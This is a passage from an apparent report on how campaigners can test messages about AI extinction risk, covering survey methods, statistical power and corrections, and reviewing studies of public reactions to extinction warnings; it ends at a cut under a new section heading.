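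General rules about persuasion don't help much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Popular theories, such as those about negative ads or testimonials, explained very little of the difference between strong and weak ads. Some features were associated with success in 2018 but not in 2020. The campaigner therefore has to test her own wordings, and what she learns will depend on the kind of test.

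### Focus groups and rating scales

In a focus group, a moderator presents a message to a few people and asks what they think. In a dial test, participants also turn a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups that used both methods in July and August 2026. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which Kokotajlo also described to senators. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

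Engagious credits the Hugging Face story with a "sizable persuasive effect". But the second script also included an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the story.

Focus groups are much better than scores at uncovering why a message fails. The line about AI making people dumber failed because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. A campaigner with only a low score for that line would not have known how to fix it.

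A rating scale is an easy way to get such scores, for instance by asking people how compelling a message is from 1 to 5, but answers bunch together. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns over AI, 75% of participants gave an average answer above "somewhat concerned". If people rate everything highly, it is hard to tell which item matters most to them.

Ratings also measure what people think of a message, which may differ from its effect on them. Suppose readers give one message an average rating of 4 and become slightly more worried, while readers of another give it a 3 and become much more worried. Within each group, the people who gave the highest ratings may well be those whose worry increased the most, but the campaigner would still be wrong to choose the message with the higher average.

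### MaxDiff

MaxDiff avoids bunching by making people choose. According to the survey company Sawtooth Software, respondents usually see four or five items at a time and pick the best and the worst. They do this eight to fifteen times, with different combinations, so that each item appears equally often. The Seismic Foundation used the method to compare messages about AI.

The simplest score for a message is

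score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message's score runs from −1, if everyone who sees it picks it as the least compelling, to +1, if everyone picks it as the most compelling. In this invented example, 100 people each see five screens, and each screen shows four of five messages. That makes 500 screens, with each message on 400 of them.

| AI could... | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
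|---|---|---|---|
| harm children | 180 | 40 | (180 − 40) ÷ 400 = 0.35 |
| escape human control | 120 | 80 | (120 − 80) ÷ 400 = 0.10 |
| take your job | 90 | 90 | (90 − 90) ÷ 400 = 0.00 |
| kill everyone | 70 | 130 | (70 − 130) ÷ 400 = −0.15 |
| help terrorists | 40 | 160 | (40 − 160) ÷ 400 = −0.30 |

Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016), in *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, found that a more elaborate score matched people's choices better than one based on counts. But any MaxDiff score only compares the messages on the list with one another. Each screen produces one "most" and one "least", so the five scores here must add up to zero. They would add up to zero even if none of the messages appealed to anyone, and one message would probably still come top.

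The method also can't show that any message changes minds, because it doesn't record what people believed beforehand and has no comparison group that saw no messages. In the example, "harm children" might have won because nearly everyone already believed it, in which case hearing it again would change very little. MaxDiff works well for cutting thirty drafts to three, but the campaigner then needs another kind of test to measure the effects of those three.

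### Before-and-after surveys

The obvious way to look for a change of mind is to ask people the same question before and after they hear the message. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

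Luck is a poor explanation for 29 upward moves against 6 downward ones. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times more probable if upward moves really were more common in that ratio than if people were equally likely to move either way. But we can't tell from this calculation why people moved. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and that people who had just listened to the speaker may have felt some pressure to report more worry.

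The estimated size of the shift is also rough, because people chose from ranges such as 20–40% and 40–60%, and the analysis used the midpoint of each range. Someone who moved from 39% to 41% would have counted as moving 20 points. A comparison audience, surveyed before and after a talk on something else, would have shown how much people's answers change just from answering twice.

### The AI Impacts survey

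In 2024 AI Impacts tested its ten arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of whom took the main version of the survey. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, explains that the survey grew to four versions because the first produced such confusing results.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the probability again.

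In the first version of AI Impacts' test, many people called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk. AI Impacts came to think the cause was the counterarguments it had listed under each argument. Among people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth versions, which left the counterarguments out. AI Impacts ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, so something else might have changed, but its explanation is probably right.

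This result matters to campaigners because their opponents will supply counterarguments. A message that works only when nobody answers it will do badly in a debate or a hearing, so campaigners have reason to test each message both alone and with the best available rebuttal. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether people were responding to the objection itself or to the fact that someone had objected.

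Even without counterarguments, the shift was small. In the main version, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. Chance alone would produce that gap between increases and decreases about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

To check whether people were responding to the content, AI Impacts included an eleventh argument as a control. It was introduced like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it ranked third from last in how much it raised their estimates. In the comments on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a reader pointed out that the argument is compelling, but as an argument about music. AI Impacts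 had asked participants how compelling each argument was without specifying what it should compel them to believe.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It gave 5% as an example of the experts' view, while participants had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who began at 24% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. A test that counts only increases as success would record that as a failure, even though the person had understood the argument.

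The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons for ranges such as 5–25% changed about as often as those who used a text box, which is odd because a small change would usually leave them on the same button. People with buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, suggested that seeing "<1%" and "1–5%" as options made low answers feel more acceptable. The 24% average, which a campaigner might quote as what Americans believe, therefore depends partly on the answer format.

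AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and found many individual answers hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%. Another reader would have struggled to answer because "substantially disempowered" could describe outcomes that didn't seem especially bad.

### Control groups and sample size

A randomised experiment deals with many of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to read either the message or something else, such as an article of the same length about gardening. Both groups hear the same news that week and answer the same questions. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, any difference between their answers is therefore the effect of the message plus random noise.

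Randomly assigning people to different messages helps only if researchers compare the groups. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly gave people one of five packets of articles. The 97 participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. However, Hou and colleagues compared these people only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys. If the later questions tended to produce more negative answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. Readers of the other four packets answered the same questions, so comparing the groups would have separated the effect of the articles from the effect of the new questions. The result about society is more reliable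 because that question stayed the same.

An experiment also has to be large enough. Its power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone supports a law, the smallest effect they can detect with that power is

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

Here *p* is the share who support the law, and N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two groups, or arms. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. If half the public supports the law, √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 and the formula becomes the one that a World Bank research blog recommends:

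1.4 × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)

With 500 people in each arm, this gives 1.4 × √(0.004) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. To find the number needed for a 3-point effect, the campaigner can turn the formula round:

people per arm = 2 × (1.4 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 4,400

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a shortcut that produces nearly the same answer. The number of people per arm is 16 times the variance (0.25 here) divided by the square of the effect, so 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,400. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

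Three points is more than the average effect of the ads that Hewitt and colleagues studied, which was 2.3 points on vote choice in the 2018 races and, in 2020, 1.2 points in lower-level races and 0.8 points in the presidential race. The surveys measured people's choices immediately after they saw the ads.

If the true effect is 3 points, an experiment with 500 people per arm will detect it only about one time in six, so a message may work even when the test finds nothing. The gap between the arms has to exceed about 6 points to count as significant, so a significant result will make the message look at least twice as effective as it is.

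By the same arithmetic, the AI Impacts survey provides little evidence about which argument is best. If it divided 500 people evenly among eleven arguments, about 45 read each one. With groups that small, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two arguments only if the shares of readers whose estimates rose differed by at least about 24 percentage points.

Testing many messages also produces false winners. If ten useless messages each have a 5% chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Researchers list the results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the message had no effect. With ten messages, they compare the smallest *p*-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015, and so on up to 0.05. They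 find the last *p*-value on the list that is at or below its limit, then accept that result and all those before it. Suppose the three smallest *p*-values are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03 and all the others are above 0.05. Three messages would pass the ordinary 5% threshold, but only the first passes after the correction.

Measuring ten outcomes for one message makes a false positive more likely, just as testing many messages does. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming their main outcome before they collect any data. It is also sensible to retest the top-scoring message on new people, because luck probably raised its first score.

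### What to measure

A message can affect what people believe, how concerned they are, which policies they support and what they do. Researchers might ask respondents how likely they think AI is to kill everyone, how much this worries them, whether they favour a ban on superintelligence and whether they would like to write to their representative now. The same message can look like a success or a failure depending on which outcome the researchers measure.

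In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income and told half of them that ChatGPT had written it. The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people slightly less interested in the policy, but it had no detectable effect on whether they supported the policy.

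People's actions may be even harder to predict. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the second study, filling the conversation with information was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

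Across the different versions of the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second). But with only 15 versions in the first study and eight in the second, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.5 or 0.7, respectively, to be statistically significant. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the relative effectiveness of messages is "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Attitudes may therefore be a reasonable stand-in when researchers can't measure behaviour, but it is safer to measure behaviour when they can, as in an experiment that emailed legislators about AI.

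### Why effects shrink outside the survey

Respondents sometimes guess what a researcher wants and try to provide it. A control group does not fully solve this, since people who have just read a warning about AI can guess the purpose more easily than a control group that has read about gardening.

Researchers have tested how much this matters by telling randomly chosen participants what the study is meant to show. *Demand effects in survey experiments* did this with more than 12,000 people and argues that online surveys are fairly robust to the problem. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, another 2,254 people understood the hint but did not detectably act on it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed such work in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the impact is probably limited and that good design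 normally prevents problems. These findings are reassuring for anonymous online surveys, but less so for surveys taken in a lecture hall while the speaker is still in the room.

The effects of a message also fade. In one experiment, people discussed social media with a chatbot, which presented a positive view of it to some of them. This improved those people's attitudes to social media by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% of its original size. A campaigner who wants to influence a vote in November should therefore survey people again some weeks after they read her message.

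Outside a survey, a message may lose the most effect because people never hear it. Surveys pay people for their attention, but a field experiment tests persuasion in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who also ran the social media experiment, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, others who had used the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

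| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Forty per cent of the people given the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations.

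We can't just divide every survey result by ten, because the two treatments differed in strength as well as setting. A passing remark is much weaker than a conversation devoted to changing someone's mind. But a newspaper article or an online ad will probably do less than the same text did in a survey, since many people will scroll past it.

### Asking readers to restate the claim

All these outcomes measure whether people moved, and a misleading message can move them too. The campaigner can measure accuracy in the same experiment by asking readers to explain the message in their own words, with the text out of sight. For the earlier example of a careful warning, about a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, she could write a scoring sheet like this before anyone reads it:

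| Part of the claim | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Everyone dies | AI does a lot of damage |
| Probability | About a third | Certain, or a tiny chance |
| Date | By 2050 | In the next few years |
| Condition | If companies carry on as they are | Whatever anyone does |
| Source | The speaker's opinion, which others dispute | Experts have calculated it |

Two people should score each answer without knowing which wording the reader saw. An AI model can do the first round of scoring if there are thousands of answers. Hou and colleagues used one to analyse their participants' writing and then checked its work by hand.

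Hou and colleagues also gave everyone a quiz on the articles and excluded people who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right. That made sense for their purpose, but a campaigner should keep these people in her results, because her real audience will include people like them. If one wording confuses more readers and she drops the confused ones, that wording will look better than it is, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

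A quiz is also easier than a restatement, since readers only have to recognise the right answer. To test whether a message gives readers a model they can share, the campaigner can ask each reader to explain it to a friend the next day, then score the friend's version.

Suppose a campaigner tests two wordings of a message. Of the people who read the short, dramatic wording, 56% support a law and 30% restate the claim correctly. Of those who read the more careful wording, 53% support the law and 65% restate the claim correctly. She would need about 4,400 readers of each wording to reliably detect the 3-point difference in support, but fewer than 50 of each to detect the 35-point difference in understanding. If her budget covers 500 readers of each, she would have strong evidence that the careful wording is easier to understand and hardly any that the dramatic one wins more support, so she should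 use the careful one.

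## What happens when the public hears an extinction warning

People usually think extinction from AI is more likely after they read or watch a warning about it, or hear one in person. How much their views change is less clear, because most of the studies are small and several had no control group.

### Articles and videos

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexia Georgiadis tested ten media items for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults, each using a different item. The items included a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and an article from the Dutch newspaper AD.

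Before and after seeing the item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century and listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up, and 40% did so, with a range from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The list is weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who has just read about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked about extinction a minute later, whether or not she believed the article. The change in estimates is better evidence, but without a control group we can't tell how much of it came from asking the same question twice. The sample was also unusual. One commenter pointed out that the participants came from the survey platform Prolific, whose American members are well educated and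 liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The rise of 6.8 points is several times what AI Impacts later found with single written arguments. Whole articles and videos give people more to respond to than a single argument does. Georgiadis's participants also started with much lower estimates than those in the AI Impacts study, who gave an average of 24% before reading anything.

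Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. The CNN clip was especially effective, and one reader of the results attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking was not especially effective, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat, who speaks well. The items differed in speaker, length, format and argument, so either reader could be right.

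The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, as *AI X-risk in the News* describes. Estimates rose most, by 11 points, after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and least, by about 4 points, after another Time article and one from Fox News. This is mildly encouraging for people who favour candour, because the bluntest author in the test did not put readers off. But only 50 people read his article, and they were asked what they believed, so we don't know whether they would have supported a shutdown.

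The Observatory drew a different lesson, that warnings work better in outlets people trust. After reading The Economist, 52% of participants became more aware of the risk, compared with about 30% for Fox News, which fewer of them trusted. With 50 people in each group, however, a study can reliably detect only a gap of about

1.4 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.28

or 28 percentage points, and this gap was 22. The two Time articles are also awkward for the theory, since the same outlet produced the largest rise in estimates and one of the two smallest.

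### Newcomers and experts

The survey at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 is the clearest evidence of who changes their mind. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Afterwards, Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had already known about the argument that AI could be an existential risk.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
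|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the argument. Nine of the people who had heard a little about it changed their estimates, and all nine raised them. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Only two experts changed their estimates, and both lowered them, which would happen by chance one time in four.

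All the groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not by itself explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. After the event, the people who knew least were the most worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to use the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human goals because they learn from human writing. Perhaps the experts had already heard the arguments, too. Opinions also hardly changed in Field's small survey of AI experts.

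The measure of familiarity is flawed because people answered it only after the talk. Those who were impressed might have realised how little they had known and chosen "a little", while those who were unmoved might have felt they had known it all already. Either reaction would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It could equally mean that listening to a fluent speaker for an hour makes a difficult question feel easier, and nobody asked the audience to restate the argument.

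This audience was very different from the general public. Before Soares spoke, the median estimate was 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard audience was told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Already, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement therefore had little room to rise. It reached 96% after the talk, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

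An argument that specialists rate poorly may still persuade newcomers. Gates and Burns surveyed machine learning researchers, who ranked Ajeya Cotra's essay on AI alignment next to last. In it, she compares humanity to a child who inherits a vast company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell which candidates are honest. Noah Wilson based a three-minute explainer on this comparison and tested it in a small pilot study. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

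Other differences between people look smaller. In Georgiadis's study, women's estimates rose 4.3 points more than men's, and estimates from people with a bachelor's degree rose 3.0 points more than those from people with other levels of education.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Campaigners usually want people to support a policy, and a frightening article may be no better at winning that support than a hopeful one. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested this for her dissertation by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

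The frightening article raised readers' perception of the existential risk from AI the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

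All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so the hopeful article may have a small advantage that the study missed, or no advantage at all. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted her results nevertheless included the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

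Johanna's explanation is that the hopeful article did well because it convinced readers that regulation would be effective, not because it made them feel hopeful. This seems to have made up for the article arousing less fear, since people who felt more fear tended to support regulation more.

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher who studied health campaigns, proposed that people who feel threatened consider whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. A smoker frightened by an advertisement can quit, but ordinary readers can't make superintelligence safe. They can only support people who might, so a warning that offers no plausible policy leaves them little to do except worry or stop believing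 it.

Johanna's data fit this theory but do not prove it. She randomly assigned the articles but not the belief that regulation works. People who already like regulation probably also think it effective, which alone would produce a link between the two answers. She used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles may have made the difference. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A better test would give everyone the same frightening article and give a random half an extra paragraph on how a particular law would reduce the danger.

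Engagious ran focus groups in the summer of 2026 that had similar results. Some liberals who liked the proposed rules doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Fear may raise support for regulation, as in Johanna's study, but it may not be necessary for that support.

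People's stated intentions changed less than their beliefs. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Johanna did not check whether they followed through. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public action.

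Two framing experiments with larger or more representative samples help show how a short text affects opinion. Brewer, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Delaware showed some Americans one sentence warning that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no such sentence and 59% of those who read a sentence about its benefits. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

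In May 2024 another group of researchers gave a sample matched to the American census a mock news article of about 400 words instead. One version described the benefits of AI for health, jobs and education, and the other described errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance. These are the changes relative to a control group of 1,330 people, who read only a definition of AI:

| Answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
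|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on areas of life such as jobs and health | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| I support the further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| It is important for the federal government to regulate AI | No significant change | +0.21 |

The article on risks changed people's expectations roughly four times as much as their support for regulation. It also made them more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. Campaigners who rely on the word of scientists may not want that effect.

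The comparison is not quite fair. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to rush through, so the article groups may have contained more careful readers. This version also dealt with nearer harms, so the two experiments do not show what 400 words about extinction would do, though they suggest that a one-line warning is a weak test of the idea.

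### Human-like language and vivid stories

Warnings about AI often describe systems that want things, think or deceive. Critics say this language makes machines seem more like people than they are, and a campaigner might worry that it frightens readers for the wrong reason. Hou and colleagues tested the complaint between January and May 2026 by giving 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. Half of the packets described the systems in human terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

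Hou and colleagues compared the two styles on 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether humans might lose control of it. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. But in an experiment with 862 Germans, machine-like wording in a news-style article made people trust AI more.

Hou and colleagues changed the style and kept the content the same, so their results don't show that a campaigner can say anything she likes about a machine's goals. "AI companies are building machines that will pursue goals of their own" makes a claim about how the machines will behave, and a reader who believes that claim has learned something she could not learn from a change of verb.

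Reading the packet of severe-risk articles gave its 97 readers a more negative view of AI's effect on society. In one excerpt, they read that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 to 1 for this change in view, meaning that the data were 147,324 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none.

The same readers showed little or no change in their views on AI replacing workers, so they had not become more pessimistic about everything. But the results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. Loss of control is the central step in most arguments for extinction, and readers may have become alarmed without accepting it. The questions about control also differed before and after the reading, which would make a real change harder to detect.

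The packet may also have led readers to describe AI in more human terms themselves. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, and in the next sentence they call one of 2.893 weak.

Stories about particular people seem to have a larger effect than human-like verbs. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version described harm to an identifiable victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, but those about individuals increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

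Extinction is hard to convey through one person's story, because it has not happened and would leave no survivors to interview. But the most compelling story in Ward's experiment was also hypothetical, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. A writer could describe one person's last day in a world where AI had escaped control. This would probably increase concern, but the person's death would not explain why the AI had escaped. A commenter on the experiment warned that concern is a good goal only if readers also understand something true.

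### Why some people reject the warning

After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, a survey found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted each of the comments from the 31% who disagreed into one or more themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
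| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| It is science fiction | 3% |

Only about 7% of the whole sample (23% of 31%) both rejected the statement and wrote that AI would not cause extinction. Many of the others who rejected it objected to how it ranked AI against other risks. The statement places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which helps some readers grasp the scale of the danger. But people who thought nuclear war was worse, or that climate change belonged on the list, could disagree with the statement while still wanting governments to act on AI.

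Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43% of those below the median age mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of older people. The researchers found this while exploring the data, so it needs confirming. It suggests that some opponents of the statement fear their own cause will lose attention. That fear led to the experiments in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

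Readers of the results disagreed about whether the statement should have mentioned climate change. One thought that leaving it out made the statement seem right-wing. Another expected that including it would annoy people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would think the comparison belittled climate change. Both were guessing. A campaigner could test this by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the statement, one comparing AI to nuclear war, one to climate change and one with no comparison.

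Many people who said AI was "not a threat yet" wrote as if today's AI being unable to kill everyone settled the matter. They may have assumed there would be plenty of time to respond later. A message can address this by explaining how quickly AI is improving and why waiting for proof would be dangerous. For people who think humans will stay in control because a computer does only what its programmers tell it, a message could explain how developers actually train a model.

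The objections people give are not always their real ones. Someone who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd may write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more considered. Answering the climate objection will not persuade such a person. The researchers could learn more by answering each person's objection and then asking them again.

### How long the effect lasts, and what 2026 changed

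Georgiadis, Johanna, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all measured opinions on the same occasion as the warning, and none checked again a month later. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and in the experiment where chatbots discussed social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If half of the rise in Georgiadis's study lasted, the average estimate would settle at about 17%, 3.4 points above where it began, but this is a guess based on research on other subjects. The effect could also grow if people who have just noticed the issue pay more attention to later news about it.

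Nearly all the results were collected when the public had heard much less about the danger. The media studies date from 2022 and 2023, and the large framing experiment from May 2024. The Harvard talk and the experiment on human-like language took place in the first five months of 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became widely known. Of the message tests described here, only the second round of Engagious's focus groups took place after that, and it had no comparison group.

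The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In December 2022, 7% named AI, rising to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. These are small online samples and the answers are rough, but the trend is large. A message that raised the average estimate by seven points in 2022 may raise it by less now if people new to the idea move most, since there are fewer of them. It may also raise it by more, because fewer people can say that AI is "not a threat yet".

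In September 2026 the warning reached more people than any researcher could have recruited for a study. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger backed him publicly. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

The following week, a poll found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half believed that the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere.

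The September poll and a YouGov survey from October 2025 asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the most widely read extinction warning so far changed people's minds. In the YouGov survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles concludes that belief then "rose on cue", but this counts people in the September poll who saw a moderate risk, and they need not think disaster likely. Counting only those who called the risk significant or almost certain gives 37%, which would look like a fall. To measure a change, a pollster would have had to ask the September question, in the same words, shortly before Coxon resigned.

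## Choosing between extinction and nearer harms as the lead

A campaigner with a few seconds of a voter's attention must decide whether to open with human extinction or to open with a nearer harm, such as job loss, and bring up extinction later, if at all. Most experiments on extinction warnings are little help with this decision because they didn't compare the warnings with messages about other harms.

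### What people pick when they have to choose

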